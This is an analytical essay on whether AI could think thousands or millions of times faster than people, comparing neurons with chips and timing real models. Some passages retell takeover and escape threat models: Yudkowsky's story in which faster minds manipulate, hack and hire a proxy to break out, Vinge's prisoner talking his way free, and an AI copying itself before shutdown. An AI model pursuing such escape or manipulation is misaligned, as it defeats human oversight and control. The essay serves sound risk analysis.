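The train in the film takes about two minutes to stop. If the film were slowed 100 times, the real train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds, abruptly enough to knock over anyone standing. At 26 times, it took a more believable 4.6 seconds.

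So the gap Critch wants to convey is about 385,000 times larger than the one on the screen. No ordinary film could show it. Nautilus' *A Photographer Who Tinkers with Time* reports that Magyar's camera can take up to 100,000 frames per second, which would slow movement about 4,000 times. Two minutes of film slowed ten million times would cover 12 millionths of a second, in which a person walking briskly moves less than the width of a human hair, so the film would look like a still photograph.

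Sandberg points out that the world is dim and noisy for fast sensors, because little light arrives in each short interval. To an eye that worked ten million times faster than ours, a sunny street would look dimmer than it looks to us under a full moon. A machine could collect light for longer to get a clear image, but it would then capture images less often.

The film does give a good idea of smaller speed factors. Its slowdown of 26 times is well within the range of 10 to 100 that Amodei expects of powerful AI. A mind watching people at that speed would have reason to be impatient, but it could not mistake them for rocks, because they are clearly people doing things. A woman is looking for something in her bag, and a man moves his hand.

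The comparison with plants adds contempt, which the film does not show. But people cut down trees because wood is useful and they don't think trees mind, not because trees are slow. People even travel a long way to photograph sloths, which are also slow. One commenter doubted that a superintelligence would be very interested in our carbon, since there is plenty elsewhere that is easier to collect. The commenter thought it might instead be interested in the only creatures known to have built a superintelligence. The speed gap suggests that people would have trouble defending themselves, but it doesn't show whether anything would want to take them apart.

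### Humanity on the fast side

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, humanity is the faster-thinking side.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The changes stop after about a month and a half. The world's scientists work out that the four million or so signals form a picture, and spend the next ten years trying to explain it. Then a second picture arrives, and ten years later a third. The pictures are frames of a video from another universe, which has different physics and apparently contains the computer that runs our universe.

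Thousands of years later, people can see that tentacled aliens are moving objects around and trying to teach them the word "rock". The aliens are evidently not very bright. People decide to look stupid too, so that the aliens will not realise their mistake. The aliens take another million years to explain how to reply. By then almost everybody is frozen, and nine geniuses at a time look after the Earth.

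In about half an hour of alien time, people learn enough about alien psychology to persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They read the aliens' physics papers, break into their computers and solve their version of protein folding. They then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive in the post. The mixture builds tiny machines, which build better machines, and humanity can finally act at a reasonable speed. The escape takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, so the speed factor is about 60 billion, which is 6,000 times Critch's figure.

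The plot resembles Vinge's house prisoner, who thinks faster than his masters and talks his way out, but it better shows how the fast side might feel. Most readers want humanity to escape and will spend little time worrying about the aliens. The plot also counters the claim that an AI could do nothing without hands, since these humans have no hands in the aliens' world until they hire someone to act for them.

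Speed is only one of the advantages that Yudkowsky gives the humans. They are also brilliant, while the aliens are so dim that even their Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates. In the closing lines, the aliens fail to realise that humanity is smarter as well as faster. In Bostrom's terms, humanity here is a speed superintelligence, a quality superintelligence and a large collective superintelligence.

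The story also requires remarkable teamwork. The nine geniuses are clones, chosen because they work well together, and computers keep them in line. About a hundred million more people are born into the crew, grow old and are frozen in turn before the plan gets properly under way. Nobody starts a war or a rival project, and nobody gives the secret away. The organisation keeps to its plan for half a billion years, which is longer than animals with backbones have lived on land. Vinge thought that a merely fast mind would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, which at his factor of a million is tens of thousands of years of its own. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, and they got in one another's way within days.

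Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* mainly to show how much a good enough mind could learn from very little data, rather than to make a point about speed. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A commenter on a 2024 animated version objected that you can't work out how an alien reproduces from a video of it touching a rock, because far too many kinds of alien might touch rocks.

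That seems right about the aliens' sex lives. Speed gives a mind time to think of more explanations, but the mind still needs evidence to choose between them. Yudkowsky accepts this limit. On average, one bit of data (a single yes or no) can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and data unrelated to a question can't help to answer it. He thinks the limit is far beyond anything human scientists have reached. Twenty well-chosen bits could in principle pick out one possibility from a million, so he may be right where the evidence is relevant. The escape doesn't depend on such deductions, though, since the humans get most of what they need by reading the aliens' papers.

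### A very fast dog

Vinge's fast dog is a good test of all these pictures. He asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would produce any human insight. At *k* = 1,000,000, the dog would live those thousand years in less than nine hours.

These pictures are frightening because people imagine the faster mind as human or better. If a dog replaces the AI, most of the menace disappears. A fast-thinking dog watching the slow commuters might learn which of them carry food, but it would not plan to take over the railway. In the table, 27 years of thinking in a day becomes 27 years of dog thinking in a day. In Yudkowsky's story, half a billion years would pass and the dogs would still not know that the stars were sending a message.

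A large speed factor proves little by itself. Anyone who cites a factor of a million also has to show that the system can do the kind of thinking that matters, and that more of it would help. This does not refute the speed argument, which already assumes that AI thinks at least as well as people. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might get further if someone rewired it cleverly before speeding it up. Bostrom's argument that a fast mind could work out how to become smart applies only to minds that can rewire themselves, which a dog's mind cannot do.

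A fast but stupid mind could win some contests. A fly has a tiny brain, but it usually escapes a human hand because it reacts sooner. Speed is enough when the task is simple and the outcome depends only on who moves first. Running a conspiracy against humanity would take more than speed, though speed might be enough for parts of it, such as copying a file before somebody unplugs the computer.

### A human, but faster

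Another commenter on Critch's film objected that it encourages people to think of AI as a sped-up human, when a real AI might divide the world into quite different concepts from ours. The commenter preferred examples that show this difference because they lead naturally to a central problem in AI safety, which is that a system may learn a goal that only resembles what people wanted.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives a reason to expect such differences. He describes a mind as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, emotional intelligence and several sorts of memory, in proportions that vary between species. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. An AI might be just as uneven. It would then have a different speed factor for each kind of thinking, high for some and low for others,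 and none for anything it could not do.

Digital minds can also do things that no speeded-up human could. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to create modern neural networks, sees their great advantage in copying and sharing (*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, 2023). What a person has learned dies with them, and teaching it to others is slow and painful. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers that store a model's knowledge. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A human running at *k* = 1,000 would still have to read every book personally and explain it to everyone else.

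"Human but faster" may be the wrong picture of AI, even for someone who is very worried about it. It leaves out abilities that could make AI more dangerous and gaps in ability that could make it less dangerous.

Critch's best defence of the speed picture was his reply to another critic, who had asked whether it gives people an accurate view of the risk or merely alarms them. He compared it with a popular alternative, the argument that humans do not much respect gorillas or ants, so there is no reason to assume that AI will respect humans. He thinks that argument depends on many assumptions about how an AI's mind works, which may turn out to be false. A speed advantage, however, would exist in most of the futures he considers likely, whether one AI makes all the decisions or an economy of AIs does.

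He is right that a comparison based on speed requires fewer assumptions, since someone can believe that computers will think faster than people without having any view about what they will think. But his own version, which compares people to plants, also assumes that the AI will care about humans as little as humans care about plants. He objects to the same sort of assumption in the comparison with gorillas and ants.

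## Comparing neurons with transistors

Speed factors in the thousands or millions usually come from comparing the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain. A computer chip consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and a clock on the chip keeps them in step. In a modern AI chip the clock ticks about a billion times a second. A brain consists of neurons, cells that signal to one another by "firing", which means sending out a brief electrical pulse, or spike. A fast neuron fires about a hundred times a second. The ratio is:

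1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10 million

This is the figure behind Critch's slow-motion film. The division is right, but it compares parts, and the speed premise concerns whole minds. How fast a mind thinks also depends on how many steps it needs for a thought, counting only steps that must follow one another:

*k* = (machine steps per second ÷ brain steps per second) × (steps the brain needs ÷ steps the machine needs)

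The clock comparison gives the first fraction. Anyone who treats 10 million as a speed factor assumes that the second fraction equals 1, meaning that a computer does the work of one spike in one clock tick.

### An allowance of a thousand steps

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a more cautious assumption in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of a single spike:

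1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

They conclude that a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, even without better hardware or better software.

Their online note, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains the allowance. It starts from a deliberately crude model of the brain, in which each neuron is either firing or not at any moment. Engineers could use many transistors to record which neurons are firing, and build circuits that work out which ones fire next. This device would run at the full speed of its transistors. But it probably wouldn't do the work of a brain, because real spikes vary in strength and fade at different rates. It also couldn't learn, because its rules would be fixed in the wiring.

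Yudkowsky and Soares then make two assumptions that they think are very generous to the brain. They suppose that it takes hundreds of transistors to represent the state of one neuron, and that those transistors must change 1,000 times in a row for every spike, because the spike meets 999 other influences on its way and each one alters the effect of the next. The machine would still finish in a millionth of a second, whereas the neuron takes a hundredth of a second.

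They aim to show what is physically possible, not to predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take or how fast any AI system will be. The 1,000 steps cover only the information that a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how much computation that takes, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in a row. A reader of the book could easily miss this, since "modern hardware" sounds like the chips that AI companies use today.

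### Fifty tokens a second

Those chips are much slower than you would expect from their clock speeds. Ege Erdil explained why in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), more than a year before the book came out. Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

He pointed out that a useful computation takes many ticks of the clock. The chip he examined, NVIDIA's A100, needs about 30 ticks to fetch a number from its nearest store of memory and 200 to 350 ticks to fetch one from the next nearest. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of numbers through many multiplications and additions. Because of the various delays, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes an A100 at least about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip reasonably busy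 takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 ticks.

A language model also does many of these multiplications in sequence. It passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications each:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

Each trip through the stack produces one token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model needs each token before it can work out the next, so it can write only 50 tokens a second. Each token takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million ticks, and a fast neuron could fire twice in that time.

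A person speaking at three words a second produces about four tokens a second, or one every 250 milliseconds, which is long enough for a fast neuron to fire 25 times. If the model takes 28 million clock ticks per token, nearly all of the advantage of its faster clock is lost, and it produces words only about 12 times as fast as the speaker.

Erdil's limit applies to serial speed and not to throughput, because the chip can work on many other people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds. His figure was an estimate for early 2024, and systems have since exceeded it: the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said one of the company's models ran at over 1,200 tokens a second that February. The 100 microseconds is roughly how long a multiplication takes when the chip's owner wants good value from the chip, and is not a physical limit. An owner who cared only about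 speed could make it faster by splitting each multiplication among many chips, although most of them would be idle most of the time.

Splitting the work causes delays of its own, which Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out in detail. In his simplest version, the time per token has two parts:

time per token = time spent passing results between chips + time spent reading the model from memory

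With more chips, each reads less from memory, but passing results between them takes longer. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, runs fastest on about 26 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and adding more would slow it down. With 26 chips, the formula gives roughly 2.6 milliseconds for passing results and 1.6 for reading memory, so the model can write at most 234 tokens a second.

Larger models are slower still. The same formula gives 148 tokens a second for GPT-3 and, based on an outside description of its design, 56 for GPT-4. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many weights writes half as fast. Engineers can recover some of the speed by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks all at once. Erdil found that this can roughly double the speed without changing the quality of the text.

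### Steps in a row

Erdil's critics mostly accept his account of today's chips but deny that the same limits apply to future machines. A matrix multiplication contains millions of small multiplications, and almost all of them could happen at once if each had its own circuit. Adding up the results takes several steps, but not many. A machine that adds a thousand numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, finishes in ten rounds. On this view, the number of steps that must happen one after another limits speed, and today's chips take far more steps than necessary because sharing circuits is cheaper.

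In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips described an extreme design with a separate multiplier for every connection in a neural network. For a model with 175 billion weights, the machine would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100 chip has. The engineer estimated that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain, but thought nobody would build it because slower chips with shared circuits earn far more money. It would also have had no use in 2024, because models left to run on their own tended to go badly wrong within minutes, and a model running a million times faster would have done so almost immediately.

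The same disagreement returned in 2025, when readers argued online over what Yudkowsky and Soares meant by "1,000 transistor operations". Some critics took it to mean all the transistor switching needed to match one spike. On that reading, 1,000 is far too low. A neuron has roughly a thousand connections, and even a simple circuit for multiplying two numbers contains about 20,000 transistors. With one such circuit per connection, a single spike would involve 20 million transistors, and one critic did not rule out billions of operations.

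Defenders replied that the 1,000 operations are sequential steps, and that any number of transistors can switch at each step. A multiplication takes about eight steps, so 1,000 steps allow about 125 multiplications in a row, and the thousand connections can all do theirs in parallel. The defenders are right about the meaning, since Yudkowsky and Soares's note describes changes that happen "in series". At least one critic withdrew the objection.

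Another accepted the explanation but thought it made the claim less alarming. If a fast mind needs a large cluster of chips instead of a single H100, there will be fewer such minds, and it is much less clear that one of them could outwit human society. It is easy to imagine one fast mind on each chip because an H100 happens to have about as many transistors as a brain has neurons, and costs roughly as much to use as a person does.

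A third critic considered 7,000 neurons, all connected to one another, and calculated that an H100 would take about a millisecond to compute one round of firing, which is only ten times faster than the neurons. But the critic multiplied two tables of numbers together, whereas one round of firing only requires multiplying a table by a single list, which takes 7,000 times less arithmetic. That arithmetic takes almost no time, but the chip also needs about 30 microseconds to fetch the 49 million connection strengths from its main memory. This limits it to being about 330 times faster than the neurons, far short of 10,000.

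### Memory, distance and heat

A brain stores knowledge in the same connections it uses to think. An ordinary AI chip keeps the model's weights in separate memory and has to read them again for every token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights running on one A100. If arithmetic were the only limit, the chip could produce around 10,000 tokens a second. But the weights take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip needs about 7 milliseconds to read them, which limits a single conversation to about 145 tokens a second. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so one reading of the weights serves them all. *SiFAR* (2026) explains that this raises total throughput but makes each user wait longer.

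Faster memory would help up to a point. In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA calculated that 128 chips with the best memory then in use could run the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion weights, at about 750 tokens a second for a single user, and that future kinds of memory would allow 1,500 to 2,800. Reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, less text in the model's context, or new methods that generate more of the text in parallel.

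These limits are optimistic because the calculation leaves out software delays and assumes that 128 chips can combine their results in 1.5 microseconds. Erdil, who took his delays from NVIDIA's software, allowed at least 6.8 microseconds and got only 122 tokens a second for the same model on H100s, even with a small model drafting the text. Arithmetic speed is not the bottleneck in either case. When Davies and colleagues gave the whole machine to one user, its main arithmetic circuits were busy at most 1% of the time.

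Taalas, a Canadian startup, has removed the trips to memory by building a model's weights into the transistors. Its first chip ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights at close to 17,000 tokens a second, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Erdil's simple formula gives at most 966 tokens a second for a Llama model of that size on H100s. But running a different model requires making a new chip. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, adds that the model dates from 2024 and that Taalas compressed its weights heavily, which tends to make a model less accurate. The chip resembles the hypothetical hard-wired brain in Yudkowsky and Soares's note, though it is much more modest, and its built-in weights can't learn either.

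The writer Gwern Branwen thinks engineers could make language models much faster still. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, he suggests merging layers to reduce the number of steps, running chips faster with much stronger cooling, and inventing a programming language in which a whole program takes only a handful of tokens. He would not be surprised if these changes together cut one programming task from 1,500 milliseconds, already very fast for 2025, to about 10. That is a guess, and some of the gain would come from using a smaller, less capable model. To make up for the lost ability, Gwern would run ten copies at once and keep the best answer.

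Distance is harder to overcome. No signal can travel faster than light, which takes about 3.3 microseconds to cover a kilometre. One reply to the engineer's proposal raised this limit as an objection. If the machine had to be a kilometre wide, and every step had to wait for a signal from the far side, it could take only about 300,000 steps a second, however fast its transistors were. That is 3,000 times the rate of a fast neuron, but far short of 10 million times.

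The engineer answered that such a machine would consist of thousands of chips, each with its own clock, rather than run from a single clock, and that a signal would only have to travel from one layer to the next. This would keep every chip working at full speed, but a signal would still take just as long to pass through all the layers, and the model could not finish a token until it had.

Clocks have nearly stopped getting faster because of heat. In the early 2000s, journalists expected processors to reach 10 or 20 billion ticks a second within a few decades, but by about 2005 Intel's processors were already too hot at nearly 4 billion. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* lists a commercial IBM processor that ran at 5.5 billion ticks a second in 2012, and a record of about 8.8 billion from the same year, which required cooling in liquid nitrogen. Since then, chips have improved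 mainly by doing more at once, so the ratio of 10 million is not growing much.

People also use heat as an argument for fast machines. One commenter on Erdil's post estimated that a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times as much as a brain, which gives off about 0.01. On this account, the brain had to run slowly because a body can't supply or remove much more energy, and engineers don't face that limit. This is a decent reason to think that human speed is not a natural maximum. But the processor's figure is for a slice of silicon a millimetre thick with a large cooler attached. A solid block the size of a brain, producing the same heat per cubic centimetre, would give off about a megawatt and destroy itself.

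### Counting operations instead of ticks

The gap between brains and chips looks very different if we compare the total computing they do. Erdil uses an estimate that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. That is about what one H100, NVIDIA's latest AI chip when he wrote, could do. By this measure, a machine with one H100 has no speed advantage over a brain, and it uses 35 times as much power (700 watts compared with 20).

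The two comparisons can both be true because the brain has far more parts. An H100 has roughly 560,000 multipliers. A brain with 86 billion neurons and a thousand connections per neuron has 86 trillion connections, about 150 million times as many. The chip's parts work 10 million times faster, but the brain's larger number of parts more than makes up for this.

The estimate of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain. If each of those connections does one operation a second, a low estimate, matching the brain's computation would take less than a tenth of an H100. The engineer who proposed the dedicated machine assumed a thousand operations a second for each connection, which would take about 43 H100s using lower-precision arithmetic. The estimate depends mostly on how often neurons fire and how much computation each firing does.

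Erdil thinks total computing power is a better guide to what AI can do than clock speed. He calculated that computing power equal to a brain's could run 2024's language models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and concluded that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. A commenter objected that a chip's operations are calculations its owner can choose and use, whereas the brain's operation count is an estimate of its internal activity. Another process might reach the brain's conclusions with far fewer operations, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic.

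Total computing power is not much help in estimating *k*, though. Erdil estimates that ten thousand H100s have as much computing power as ten thousand brains. They could work as one mind at *k* = 10,000, or only as ten thousand minds at *k* = 1, depending on whether signals can travel through the machine fast enough.

### Which speed factors are possible?

The table combines these limits for a machine that works like a brain. It assumes that a brain takes a hundred steps a second, that each step may need a signal from anywhere in the machine, and that matching one brain requires one H100.

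| Speed factor (*k*) | Time for one step | Distance light travels in that time | H100 chips needed | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 microseconds | 30 kilometres | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 metres | 10,000 | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 3 metres | 1 million | 700 megawatts |
| 10,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 30 centimetres | 10 million | 7 gigawatts |

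At *k* = 10,000, the machine would fit into an ordinary data centre. H100s could not run it at that speed, because they take several microseconds just to combine their results, but specialised chips might, and no physical law rules this out. Even if a brain needs 43 chips instead of one, the machine would use about 300 megawatts, which a power station can supply. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have fairly good grounds for calling a factor of 10,000 physically possible.

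A millionfold speedup would be extraordinarily difficult because the machine would have to shed 700 megawatts of heat from a space about three metres across. Gwern quotes the programmer John Carmack, who imagines a computer that gives off a gigawatt in a swimming pool of coolant.

A speed-up of 10 million times, the most famous figure in the speed argument, is out of reach for a brain-like machine built from anything like current hardware. It would require fitting ten million chips, using the output of several power stations, into a box 30 centimetres wide. Future chips will be smaller and more efficient, and a mind that needed far less computing than a brain would escape these limits.

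None of this predicts how fast AI will be, because the hardware gives only the first fraction in the formula. The second depends on how many steps a particular AI needs for a particular thought, and nobody can work that out from a chip's clock speed. One commenter on Erdil's post pointed out that fast hardware also lets a machine succeed with an inefficient method. If a machine takes ten times as many steps as a brain but does each step ten times faster, it will think as well as a person at the same speed.

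The first AI to match people at a task might be slower than they are. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat the world chess champion in 1997. Erdil argued that a program on an ordinary computer could have played at that level if it had much more time to think than its opponent. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have helped so much. Erdil accepted that machines may pass quickly from much slower than people to much faster, but he did not think high serial speed was the reason.

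Some people who reject the clock comparison still expect fast AI. One commenter agreed that dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate is the wrong calculation, but was confident that AI would eventually do everything a company founder does at least 10 to 100 times faster, except when waiting for other people. Amodei gives the same range for powerful AI, and it is much easier to reach than a 10,000-fold speedup. Erdil's figures suggest that language models had already reached the low end of this range in 2024, at least for producing words. But producing words faster doesn't necessarily mean thinking faster. An AI that writes 50 times as fast as anyone speaks can still take longer than a person to reach a conclusion if it has to write a thousand tokens of reasoning and the person sees the answer at a glance.

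## How fast AI systems think in practice

Anyone can time the AI systems now on sale, whereas much of the argument about transistors concerns machines that nobody has built. Most of the leading systems are language models, whose speed is usually measured in tokens per second.

A language model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so an answer of 1,000 tokens normally takes about 1,000 runs of the model in a row. When it reads a document, all the tokens are already there, so the chips can process thousands at once. A model can therefore read a long report in seconds and then spend minutes writing about it.

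Running more copies does not shorten the chain. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, produced 163 tokens a second from a model with 397 billion weights when it handled one request at a time. With 256 requests at once, it finished 7.33 requests a second, but each one took about 35 seconds on average (256 ÷ 7.33).

### Measured speeds

In May 2026 Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI services, timed Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat (2026). Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, was then the most capable downloadable model for programming. It ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Each chip is the size of a dinner plate and has 44 gigabytes of memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. At four bits each, the model's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, so they need at least 12 chips. Cerebras spreads them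 over about 20.

Each token passes through the chips in order, and other customers' tokens follow close behind in other layers of the model. James Wang, who runs product marketing at Cerebras, compares the tokens to people queuing for bagels. Queuing lets the chips process more tokens per second in total, but each customer's text is generated faster because the trips to memory are short.

Cerebras's 981 tokens a second was 23 times the speed of the median service offering the same model, which implies a median of about 43. But the median depends on the date and on which services are counted. CoreWeave (2026), a rival of Cerebras, published an Artificial Analysis chart from a few days later. It shows 11 services running Kimi K2.6 at 22 to 205 tokens a second, with a median of 78. Cerebras was about 13 times as fast as that median.

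Newer figures are not directly comparable. On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis began including the wait before the first token in "output speed", according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The 981 figure would have been lower under that definition. Artificial Analysis also no longer lists Cerebras as a provider of Kimi K2.6, which a newer Kimi model has replaced.

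Most customers of the leading companies get much lower speeds. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at 54 tokens a second, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 69. Some smaller companies' models are faster. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which draws on Artificial Analysis, puts Celeris-1 first at 743 tokens a second and Beam 1.0 second at 347. But Beam 1.0 scores only 18 on Artificial Analysis' index of ability, while the best model scores 65.

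### Compared with a person

At three quarters of a word per token, 981 tokens a second is about 736 words a second. A person speaks about three words a second, and a very good typist types two. Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), a review of 190 studies, found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four a second.

| Human activity | Words per second | Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | GPT-6 Astra at standard speed |
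|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 4 | 185 times faster | 10 times faster |
| Speaking | 3 | 245 times faster | 14 times faster |
| Fast typing | 2 | 370 times faster | 20 times faster |

If each word counted as a thought, the speed factor would be in the low hundreds for an exceptionally fast service and between 10 and 20 for an ordinary one. The ordinary figure has barely changed since 2024, when Erdil's estimate came to about 12 times the speed of speech, even though models have become far more capable.

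None of these systems writes close to 10,000 times as fast as a person speaks. That would take 40,000 tokens a second, which is 41 times the Kimi figure. The hard-wired Taalas chip produces 17,000 tokens a second, more than 4,000 times as fast as a person speaks, but it runs a small model from 2024. The speed premise, however, requires an AI that thinks at least as well as people.

### Ten bits a second

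But words are a poor measure of thought. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated how much information people convey through their actions, in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A typist at 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter conveys only about one bit, so the typist conveys about ten bits a second. They found similar rates for speech, expert video-game play and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded.

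Human senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, about a hundred million for every bit a person puts out, and the brain has to work out which of them matter. Counting words would miss this work. A goalkeeper who dives the right way conveys perhaps one bit, without speaking, after the brain has processed all the information needed to judge the shot.

Zheng and Meister believe that deliberate thought is slow, since people seem to follow only one train of thought at a time. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorise it at about 12 bits a second before they make any moves, so slow hands can't explain that rate. Zheng and Meister's finding suggests that people are unlikely to type as fast as an AI produces text, but it also means that comparing typing speeds leaves out most of what a brain does.

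The rate at which a model produces words is an equally unreliable measure of how fast it thinks. Many models write long private notes before they answer, and Artificial Analysis counts all of those notes in the output speed, even pages of false starts.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 show how much this can matter. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at their maximum effort settings, they got the same score on its tests, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. Combining those counts with the standard speeds gives:

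- GPT-6 Astra: 27,000 ÷ 54 = 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes
- Claude Fable 5.1: 78,000 ÷ 69 = 1,130 seconds, or about 19 minutes

Fable writes faster, but Astra finishes in less than half the time.

### Timing whole tasks

A better test is to give a person and an AI the same task and, if their results are equally good, divide the person's time by the AI's.

The Kimi test allows a rough comparison with a person. Artificial Analysis sent the model a 10,000-token programming request and received a 500-token answer in 5.6 seconds from the version running on Cerebras, and in 163.7 seconds from the developer's own service. A person would need about 32 minutes to read that much text at an ordinary pace and at least three minutes to type the answer. That makes the Cerebras version about 370 times as fast as the person, and the developer's version 13 times as fast. These ratios would be higher if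 they included time for the person to think, but lower if the person skimmed the request, as a programmer probably would.

The estimated speed advantage is smaller for professional work. GDPval is a set of tasks from occupations such as law and engineering that took experienced professionals an average of about seven hours per task. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, it estimated that leading models finished the tasks roughly 100 times faster. The estimate included only the models' running time, not the time people would need to check or correct the work. Graders preferred the professional's work to the best model's in slightly more than half of cases.

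A model that writes faster does not finish such tasks faster by the same factor. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports that a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed GDPval tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, with no loss of quality. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says the fast version writes up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. If it wrote 14 times as fast in the test, about 12% of the standard version's time must have been spent on something other than writing, such as running programs. Er works for Cerebras, which supplied the chips and ran the test.

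In another Cerebras test, the fast version answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes to reach comparable accuracy. If the questions ran one at a time, the fast version averaged 16 seconds per question and Claude Fable 5 averaged nearly two minutes. Each question took longer than that if many ran at once.

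The most capable systems can be fairly slow. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the highest-scoring model takes an average of 41.5 minutes per task, excluding the time its tools take to run. It would be 100 times as fast as a person only if the average task took a person 69 hours. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* gives 0.6 minutes per task for GPT-6 Luna at its low effort setting, which would be 100 times as fast as someone who needed an hour. These times include tasks the models get wrong.

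Tasks that involve operating a computer are slow too, because the model has to look at the screen, click on something and look again. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on one test of this kind and succeeds 72.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes and succeeds less often.

### Length is not speed

Time horizons, a well-known measure of AI progress, are expressed in hours and are easily mistaken for a measure of speed. In a November 2026 report on the AI abilities that matter for AI research, METR found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

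METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and then gives the tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The 27 hours are therefore the time a person would need. A model that finished such a task in ten minutes and one that took a week would have the same time horizon if both succeeded half the time. The rise from one hour to 27 means that models can complete much longer tasks, but it doesn't show whether they have become faster or slower.

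The time horizon bears on the other half of the speed premise, that an AI can think as well as a person for long enough to matter. Suppose a model reliably goes wrong after doing work that would take a person an hour. At *k* = 1,000, it would reach that point in under four seconds, and further work would only add mistakes. Speed is much more useful with a time horizon of 27 hours. At *k* = 100, the model could attempt a task of that length in about 16 minutes and, if it failed, try again the same morning.

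### Eleven days for Fermat

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous problem in number theory, in the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under the direction of one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun similar work in 2024 with five years of funding.

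Eleven days instead of several years looks like a speed factor in the hundreds, but much of the difference could come from numbers. Nobody knows how much human work the whole proof would have taken, so suppose it was 20 years for one expert working 2,000 hours a year, or 40,000 hours. Suppose also that there were 50 agents and that they worked around the clock:

50 agents × 11 days × 24 hours = 13,200 agent-hours

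On those assumptions, the team finished about 660 times sooner than the single expert would have. A factor of 50 comes from the number of agents and about 4.4 from working around the clock. Each agent was only about 3 times as fast as the expert (40,000 ÷ 13,200). If the job would have taken the expert 200 years instead, each agent would have been 30 times as fast.

Even that remainder is not quite the speed factor, because some agents may have waited for others or repeated their work. A proof of this kind is also unusually easy to divide. Once the agents agree on the exact statement of a smaller result, one can prove it while another uses it, and the computer checks both. The novel in the typing example could not be written this way. A large team can produce an impressive result even if no member thinks very fast, which is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to his speed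 superintelligence.

The distinction between more agents and faster agents may not matter for Karnofsky's question of whether AIs could overpower humanity, since if 50 agents finish in 11 days, the work is done in 11 days either way. It does matter for predicting what they will do next, since adding chips would increase the number of agents but not their speed.

### Speed, quality and cost

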